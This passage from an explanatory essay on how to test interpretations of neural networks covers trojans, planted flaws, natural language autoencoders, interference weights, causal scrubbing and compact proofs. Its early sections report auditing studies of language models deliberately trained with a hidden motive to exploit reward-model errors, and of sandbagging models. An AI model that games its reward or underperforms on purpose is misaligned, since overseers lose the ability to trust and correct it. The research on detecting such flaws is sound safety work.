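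Internal access also played a modest role in other experiments. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) found that internal tools improved on simple baselines, but methods using only the model's text did best. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team with access to both the models' internals and their text correctly classified only one of five models in the first phase, partly because of false alarms.

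### Finding the motive behind the habits

In several experiments, researchers have planted the same flaw in a language model, a hidden motive to exploit known errors in the reward model, which is the program that scores the language model's answers during training. The motive causes dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, and the investigator has to discover what connects them. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an investigator that could chat, search data and use interpretability tools. It succeeded in 13% of runs. When the researchers ran many investigators in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%, so a score can depend heavily on how much investigation the researchers do.

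In those experiments, investigators could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the flawed model, but not with one whose training data left out the documents used to plant the motive. The autoencoder may therefore have been mainly a roundabout way to search the training data. For this reason, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained their tools only on general text.

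The natural language autoencoder, a new interpretability tool, has two parts. The first is a language model that turns a list of activations *h* into a written description. The second turns the description back into activations *ĥ*. Training adjusts both parts to make the average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² small, so the description has to preserve information about the activations. This objective doesn't require every statement in the description to be true, and some are false.

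Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that investigators with no training data to search found the flawed model's motive 12% to 15% of the time with a natural language autoencoder, and less than 3% of the time without one. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. The natural language autoencoder started as a copy of the flawed model, so it may have retained some information from the planted documents, but auditors of a real model could build one the same way. It did not help investigators who could search the early training data, because a simple search often turned up the documents almost at once.

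The new tool also did not significantly increase the number of odd habits that investigators found. It mainly helped them connect a habit they had already noticed with the motive behind it. An evaluation has to score both habits and motive to show that the tool helped explain failures but was little help in finding them.

### Planted flaws and natural ones

A planted flaw can be easier to find than a natural one. Casper and colleagues note that trojans tend to create an unusually strong link between the trigger and the answer. Investigators also know that a flaw exists, and in the image experiments they knew which wrong answer the flaw caused. But planted flaws can also be harder to find, because natural errors often make some sense. A person might guess that forks push a classifier towards food, but not that they push it towards cicadas.

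A tool's score also depends on how the flaw was planted. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless flaws in a small language model, including a preference for Italian food and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They planted each flaw with seven training methods, and adjusted the training so that every version of the model showed the flaw about equally often. The tools' scores still varied widely between versions. Flaws were often harder to detect when the team planted them during a stage of the model's original training, which is more realistic than adding them afterwards. They were generally much harder to detect in models that had learned them by training on another model's answers. A tool's score on one planted flaw is therefore weak evidence of how it would do on the same flaw planted differently, and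 even weaker evidence of how it would do on a natural flaw.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested tools on natural behaviour. They built a program that looks for unexpected answers in ordinary conversations and then edits the prompts to find out what caused them. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 gave the wrong output range for a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 answers. When the program renamed the two parameters "a" and "b" without changing the arithmetic, the error appeared in only 1 of 30, so the original names had evidently misled the model.

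Karvonen and colleagues then gave other language models the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked them to predict whether the edit would change the behaviour. This task is close to the one in the adversarial criterion. Some of the predictors could also use one of three tools that read activations: sparse autoencoders, natural language autoencoders, or activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about activations. None of the tools improved the predictions, and this held for both target models and for predictors from all three companies.

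The tools' output nearly always mentioned both the part of the prompt that mattered and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. Among the edits that changed the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's output described the prompt detail as the cause in only 0.6% of cases. This helps explain why the same tools do better with planted flaws. An investigator who sees activations about reward models while the target is writing a recipe has a clue, because nothing in the conversation explains them. But when parameter names mislead a model, the names are already in the prompt, so finding them in the activations adds little.

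Other kinds of interpretation might still help. Karvonen and colleagues did not let the predictors edit prompts or activations, since that would come close to running the experiment whose results they were supposed to predict. They also did not test tools that work from weights or circuits, such as the eigenvectors of a bilinear layer. And some of the effects may be impossible to predict by any method, so nobody knows how much better the predictions could have been.

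Tools have sometimes led people to the cause of a natural failure. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Descriptions from the natural language autoencoder suggested that the model kept representing the user's first language as something other than English. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts but not the answers. But Karvonen and colleagues report that a language model could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. To measure what the tool contributed, researchers would need to compare investigators who have it with others who have only the description.

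### Naming a trigger without explaining the response

Even a perfect score on the trojan benchmark would leave much of the network's behaviour unexplained. For example, "fork" is the correct trigger for "cicada", but it works only 30.8% of the time, and identifying it doesn't explain why only some photographs of forks change the classification.

Suppose one network responds to a fork's prongs and another to a fork lying beside a plate. People could get full marks for both networks by choosing "fork" from the list. But a garden rake might fool only the first network, and a fork on a bare table might fool only the second. The benchmark could test for this difference by adding a second round, in which people who have named the trigger predict the network's answers to new photographs of forks, rakes and plates.

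## Does breaking a network measure explanation, or something else?

Under the adversarial criterion, people earn credit for knowing that forks make the classifier answer "cicada", because they can use that knowledge to make it fail. Whether they have explained anything depends on what counts as an explanation.

### What if things had been different?

According to the philosopher of science James Woodward (1997), an explanation must show both why people should have expected a result and how the result would have changed under different conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* gives the example of the electric field around a long charged wire. Coulomb's law and the shape of the wire explain the field's strength, and the same law gives the field if someone bent the wire into a loop or flattened it into a plane. The wire's colour is not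 part of the explanation, because repainting the wire would not change the field.

Gao and colleagues' bracket circuit explains the model's answers in this sense. People can use it to work out what would happen if they added a comment, lengthened the list or removed a bracket. It covers both the changes that make the answer wrong and those that leave it right.

The success of an optimised attack shows only what happens if these pixels of this photograph change by these amounts. The gradient behind the attack shows a little more, the effect of any tiny change to the photograph. Woodward compares generalisations by their invariance, the range of changes over which they keep holding. Hooke's law, which says that a spring's pull is proportional to its extension, fails if the spring stretches too far, while the law of gravity holds over a much wider range. A gradient usually holds only for images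 close to one photograph, and the next photograph needs a new one. On Woodward's account, a gradient is therefore an explanation of a sort, but a poor one.

If an explanation only had to answer what-if questions, as in Woodward's condition, nobody would need interpretations of neural networks. A computer with a copy of the weights can compute the exact answer to every such question about a network's outputs. The encyclopedia describes a general objection of this kind from the philosophers Franklin-Hall and Weslake, who argue that the condition always favours explanations at the lowest level of detail.

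Other philosophers want an explanation to describe the mechanism, meaning the parts and steps that produce the result. A randomised trial can show that a drug causes recovery without showing how the drug works. Similarly, a copy-paste attack that puts a traffic light beside a bee shows that something about the traffic light makes the classifier answer "fly", but not which steps inside the network produce that answer. The bracket attacks came from a description of the steps, so they can also test that description.

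### Seeing consequences without calculating

A person can use a list of a network's weights to answer what-if questions without understanding the network, and a second philosophical account addresses this gap. In *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding*, de Regt and Dieks (2003) proposed a criterion for whether a theory is intelligible in a given context. As stated in full in the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of de Regt's later book, *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, the criterion is that a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic qualitative consequences "without performing exact calculations".

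This criterion is stricter than a ban on search. It rules out Pearce and colleagues' full adversarial mask, which nobody could draw without computing the pseudoinverse, but it allows their border attack and the addition of a baseball to a whale image that makes the network classify it as a shark.

An interpretation can be intelligible to one researcher and not to another, because what people can see without calculating depends on their skills. Someone used to thinking in rotations may quickly see which wrong answers the modular addition network scores highest, while someone else would have to compute the cosines.

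Recognising qualitative consequences is also a fairly weak achievement. In the work on repeated names, the circuit's rule correctly implied that an extra "Mary" would cause more errors, but it was badly wrong about how many. The review of de Regt's book raises a related worry about just-so stories, which are easy to follow but were invented to fit the known facts. De Regt requires an explanation to agree with the evidence and be consistent, and a just-so story seems able to do both. Predicting an attack in advance offers some protection, because a story invented to explain one failure will often be wrong about the next.

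So a hand-built attack can be evidence of explanation on both accounts. To plan one without calculation, a person needs a description that covers new inputs and that a human can reason with. But neither account requires the predicted result to be a failure, or anyone to cause it. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* argues that control over a phenomenon cannot be the ultimate criterion for understanding, since people can't always intervene. Anticipating what something will do also demonstrates understanding. Someone who could predict which ordinary photographs a classifier will get wrong would show as much understanding as someone who builds a new image to fool it.

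### Errors from a mechanism that works as described

When the small language model closes a long nested list with "]", its bracket circuit goes through the same steps as it does for a short list. Nothing inside the model has malfunctioned, and the answer is an error only because programmers want brackets to match.

If people had wanted the model to report whether opening brackets are frequent in the text, the same answer to the same list could have been right. A researcher who predicted that answer from the circuit would have run the same risk of being wrong. Yet a strict adversarial criterion gives credit for the prediction only if the model is meant to close lists. This is strange for a measure of explanation, because the network and the description of it are the same in both cases.

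Defenders can reply that people can often predict a correct answer from the task alone, but not an error. This is a good reason to use errors rather than ordinary correct answers as tests, but it applies equally to anything else the task doesn't determine, such as the strength of the averaged signal or the order in which the addition network ranks its wrong answers.

Whether some outputs count as errors also depends on the network's purpose, which nobody has stated. CLIP labels an apple as an iPod when a handwritten note saying "iPod" is attached to it. That label is wrong if the question is what kind of object the picture shows, but less clearly wrong if someone is using CLIP to find pictures that mention iPods. Two researchers could therefore agree about everything CLIP computes and still disagree about whether the attack worked.

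The objection therefore shows that failure is not part of what makes something an explanation. The objection matters less to engineers, who already have a purpose for the network and want to know where it departs from that purpose. To predict a failure, they need to know both what the network computes and what it should compute, and a mistake about either can make the prediction wrong. Researchers made the second kind of mistake with the picture of the amphibious vehicle, because they misjudged what the correct label meant.

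### Weights that ordinary text never uses

An attack may also work through connections that have no role in the network's normal behaviour. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) describes how superposition produces them. If two layers store more features than they have dimensions, the connections between those features also have to share too little space. Some of the resulting connections, called interference weights, do not help the network or even make it worse. These connections are real, and Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that they are one cause of adversarial examples.

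*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a 2026 Transformer Circuits Thread note by Nicholas Turner, Jeffrey Wu and Joshua Batson at Anthropic, identifies an interference weight in a trained one-layer transformer. To complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", the model has to predict "E" after the token "IN". But the largest direct weight from "IN" favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever this weight affects the prediction, it makes the prediction worse.

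Turner and colleagues wrote out all the direct connections between the model's tokens, positions, features and outputs. This turned 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million connections, which they measured in two ways. A connection's helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when they remove it. Its effectiveness is the size of its effect on the output probabilities, whether good or bad:

effectiveness = ½ E[Var*ₚ*(*a*)].

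Here *a* lists what the connection adds to the score of each possible next token, Var*ₚ* is the variance of those amounts when each token is weighted by its probability *p*, and E is an average over the text. If a connection adds *c* to the score of a single token with probability *q*, the variance is *c*²*q*(1 − *q*). That is 0.25*c*² when *q* is one half, but only about 0.0001*c*² when *q* is 0.0001. A large weight can therefore have almost no effect if it affects the score of a token that other parts of the model make very unlikely. The weight from "IN" to "utions" is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN".

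Most connections matter little on ordinary text. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. The most effective connections were overwhelmingly helpful.

An attacker, however, can look for text in which nothing outweighs "utions". If the model then completes "IN" with "utions", the attack has exposed a connection that never improved a prediction in training. An interpretation that omits this connection might still correctly describe how the model completes words in everything people normally write. Similarly, Hooke's law can correctly describe a spring that someone later stretches until it breaks.

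Still, the connection is part of the network, and anyone relying on a description that omits it will get some what-if questions wrong. Casper valued interpretations partly because the inputs that matter may be ones nobody has collected, and interference weights could be important for those inputs. Sometimes the neglected weights are the subject of the interpretation. Land and Bartolo made predictions about tokens whose embeddings had barely changed during training, so a test on common tokens would not have checked those predictions.

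Olah and colleagues think that how much interference weights matter depends on people's goals. They consider it quite likely that researchers can ignore these weights when studying alignment (whether a model's aims match what people intend), but they are not fully convinced. Researchers can deal with the problem by stating which inputs their interpretation covers. "This model averages brackets in ordinary Python files" is a narrower claim than "this model averages brackets in any text", and a bizarre string of tokens is a fair test only of the second.

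Researchers could investigate what an attack exploits by testing it on a copy of the model with the least effective 70% of connections removed. If the attack still works, it does not need those connections. If it fails, it probably depends on connections that hardly matter in normal use. The test would not separate these cases perfectly, because connections of moderate effectiveness include both helpful and harmful ones. Researchers would also still have many connections to interpret, since 47.6% of the connections that Turner and colleagues sampled were helpful on average.

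### What other tests catch and miss

Ablation tests avoid both objections, because researchers can run them on ordinary inputs and do not need the network to fail. A circuit is necessary for a behaviour if removing it destroys the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour survives when researchers remove everything else.

Tests of necessity and sufficiency can give different results. If two attention heads can each do a task alone, each is sufficient and neither is necessary, so removing just one changes nothing. A neuron that always outputs the same number may be necessary because later parts depend on that number, even though it carries no information about the input. Gao and colleagues' bracket circuit passed both tests, but ablation mainly shows where a computation happens, so a circuit could pass them while doing something quite different from what its description claims.

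Causal scrubbing, which researchers at Redwood Research proposed in 2022, tests claims about what each part of a network responds to. If someone claims that a neuron responds only to the number of brackets in a text, the tester replaces the neuron's activation with its activation on another text with the same number of brackets. The tester makes such replacements throughout the network, and if the claims are right, performance should hardly change. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn used this kind of replacement to test their account of the MNIST network.

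The choice of test inputs limits what scrubbing can reveal. Suppose every text in the test has 20 tokens, and one researcher claims that the bracket head passes on the number of opening brackets while another claims that it passes on the average number per token. Texts with the same number of opening brackets also have the same average, so both claims permit the same replacements and get the same score. A text of 40 tokens would separate the claims, and Gao and colleagues used longer text in their attack. Scrubbing could also separate them if the test included texts of different lengths, but someone would first have to realise that length matters.

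A third alternative is to test understanding by using it to prove that a network is mostly right. Such a proof can limit the share of inputs on which the network fails, whereas an attack shows that it fails on at least one. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross and colleagues used interpretations to shorten such proofs for small transformers that pick the largest of *K* numbers.

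For example, if *K* is 4 and the numbers run from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs. Running the network on all of them proves its accuracy exactly and requires no understanding. Now suppose we interpret the network as attending mainly to the largest number and copying it. A proof could examine how the network treats the 64² = 4,096 possible pairs of numbers and assume the worst about everything the interpretation leaves out. This proof is much shorter but guarantees a lower accuracy. If the network often attends to smaller numbers, the guarantee becomes very weak. Gross and colleagues found that the tightness of the guarantee can therefore measure how faithful the interpretation is.

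Networks with no failing inputs can do well on this test. A short proof that a network is always right would be excellent evidence for the interpretation behind the proof, even though no attack on that network could succeed.

The main obstacle is that a real network never matches a neat description exactly. Small errors without any pattern remain at each step, and a proof has to allow for all of them pushing the answer in the same wrong direction. If 100 errors can each change a score by 0.01, the proof must allow for a total change of 1, even though errors in random directions would typically add up to only about 0.1. Gross and colleagues suggest estimating typical errors instead, which would give up the worst-case guarantee. That guarantee is valuable when an attacker chooses the input, since attackers can sometimes line up many small effects.

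So far the method has worked on one-layer transformers with attention heads but no layers of ordinary neurons. The researchers could not greatly shorten the part of the proof about how the network turns the number it attends to into an answer. They also say their proofs led to no qualitatively new insights.

| Test | Mistake it can expose | Mistake it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-built attack | The description is wrong about unusual inputs | The description is wrong about something that never causes an error |
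| Removing the circuit | The behaviour does not need the circuit | The circuit computes something else |
| Removing everything else | The circuit lacks an essential part | The full network does the task in another way |
| Causal scrubbing | A part responds to something the description leaves out | The description confuses two properties that always occur together in the test inputs |
| Compact proof | The description fits the weights too loosely to guarantee much | The description is wrong about something that does not affect accuracy |

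### Attacking the interpretation instead

People can also search for inputs on which the interpretation fails. If someone claims that a neuron responds only to dogs, a critic can look for a photograph that activates the neuron but contains no dog. This test doesn't require the network to give a wrong answer, so nobody has to decide what the network is for.

Automatic search is much more informative here than in an ordinary attack, because an interpretation passes a severe test if a thorough search finds no counterexample. The search should still be limited to the kind of input the interpretation covers, such as natural photographs, because gradient descent can probably find a strange pattern that excites almost any neuron.

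In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) applied this approach to sparse autoencoders and transcoders. A transcoder learns to imitate a layer of a language model using features that people can label. Researchers often treat these features as descriptions of the model itself, so it matters whether the imitation stays accurate when the input changes.

The experiment covered nine of these imitations across five language models, including GPT-2. Ladner and Althoff picked a word in each sentence and recorded the 20 features most active on it. They then replaced one word of the earlier text with a synonym, or replaced every content word. In the strongest version, a language model rephrased the sentence but kept the chosen word. They compared the features before and after using the Jaccard index, which is the number of features on both lists divided by the number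 on at least one. If two lists of 20 share ten features, the index is 10/30, or 0.33.

Swapping in one synonym lowered the index in each imitation's worst layer from 1 to between 0.27 and 0.70. A full paraphrase lowered it to between 0.05 and 0.38. An index of 0.05 means the lists share only about two of their 20 features. The drops of 73% and 95% that the paper highlights are for the worst of the nine imitations, a sparse autoencoder for GPT-2.

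These numbers alone don't show that the interpretations are wrong. Ladner and Althoff report that the underlying model changed its predicted next token for 21% of the minor paraphrases. If the model does something different after a paraphrase, a faithful interpretation should change too. Some synonyms may also have changed the meaning, since a word with several senses has different synonyms for each. A better test of the features would separate the paraphrases that changed the model's prediction from those that didn't, although the model could still reach the same prediction in a different way.

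The paper's opening example should be interpreted with similar caution. In a sentence about culturing a sample, all four features with biological labels drop out of the top eight for the word "culture". Ladner and Althoff produced this change with a gradient search among the activations between those of the original sentence and its paraphrases, but they do not give an actual sentence that has the same effect.

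Their second measure handles a fragile model better, because it compares the model and its imitation on the same activations. The imitation passes at level δ if, for every set of activations in a region around the sentence, each of its output values is within δ of the true one. A search for the largest difference gives a lower limit on the smallest δ that would pass, and a program that reasons about the whole region at once gives a guaranteed upper limit. For GPT-2, both limits rose in the later layers, so the growing error doesn't come only from the program overestimating it.

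Ladner and Althoff then retrained a sparse autoencoder from the middle of GPT-2 to keep this error small throughout the region. The guaranteed limit on the error fell by about 90%, and the average number of active features fell by 81%, to 13.9. But they could guarantee survival under every change in the region for only two or three of the top 20 features. They attribute this to the fragility of GPT-2 itself. The size of the region may also contribute, because the region is a box around the activations that the paraphrases produced, and it includes combinations of activations that may not correspond to any sentence.

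A stable list of features would not be enough either. As Ladner and Althoff point out, an imitation that always activated the same features would get a perfect Jaccard index while describing nothing. A good interpretation has to change when, and only when, the network's computation changes.

### Does an interpretation have to be useful?

The disagreement over the adversarial criterion is partly about what interpretability research is for. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* that explanations are valuable only if the people who receive them can understand and act on them. They consider faithfulness usually necessary but not sufficient, because a correct explanation may still be too coarse to help.

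Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify 617 papers on explainability from leading machine learning conferences. It classified 77% as proposing new methods and only 11% as including studies with users. Of the 34 researchers and practitioners they surveyed, 44.1% did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, although about three quarters found explanation methods at least moderately helpful. If many users can't tell good explanations from bad ones, their satisfaction is weak evidence that the explanations are right. Moshkovitz and colleagues mainly criticize methods that claim to help people, not research whose main goal is scientific understanding.

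Lee and colleagues also judge interpretations by what they can do. Besides predicting failures, they want interpretations to help people repair known faults and detect bad reasoning that the output doesn't reveal because the answer is correct. They require claims to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. None of the four families of methods they assess meets all three standards. Sparse autoencoders fail on reproducibility and get a "maybe" on the other two.

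*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) defends the search for deep theories even before they have practical uses, comparing their role in AI to that of genetics in epidemiology. But Potts also wants more methods with a clear path from analysis to better models. To assess a particular model's risks in the near term, Potts would rely on large teams of people and AI systems trying to expose its weaknesses through its behaviour. Potts would the develop interpretability for the longer term, when such tests start to break down. Interpretability therefore has to compete with methods that need no account of a network's internals when the task is to find inputs that make the network fail.

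Researchers argued over the same choice in late 2025. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, said in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. It now preferred to work directly on important safety problems and measure progress on proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for those problems. Leo Gao of OpenAI, who led the work on the bracket circuit, defended the goal of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* and pointed to progress in finding simple and faithful circuits. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists pragmatic and ambitious interpretability among six current research orientations.

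The adversarial criterion does not suit either pragmatic or ambitious researchers very well. A pragmatic researcher wants to find failures and cares little whether an input came from an interpretation or from gradient search, so the rule against search looks like an unnecessary restriction. An ambitious researcher counts a complete account of the addition network as a success, even though nobody can make that network fail.

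Pragmatic and ambitious researchers would also score the same experiment differently. Suppose one group receives the model and a description of its bracket circuit, another receives only the model, and both have an hour to find lists that the model closes wrongly. A pragmatic researcher would count the failing lists each group found, while an ambitious researcher would ask both groups to predict the model's answers to new lists, including ones it closes correctly.
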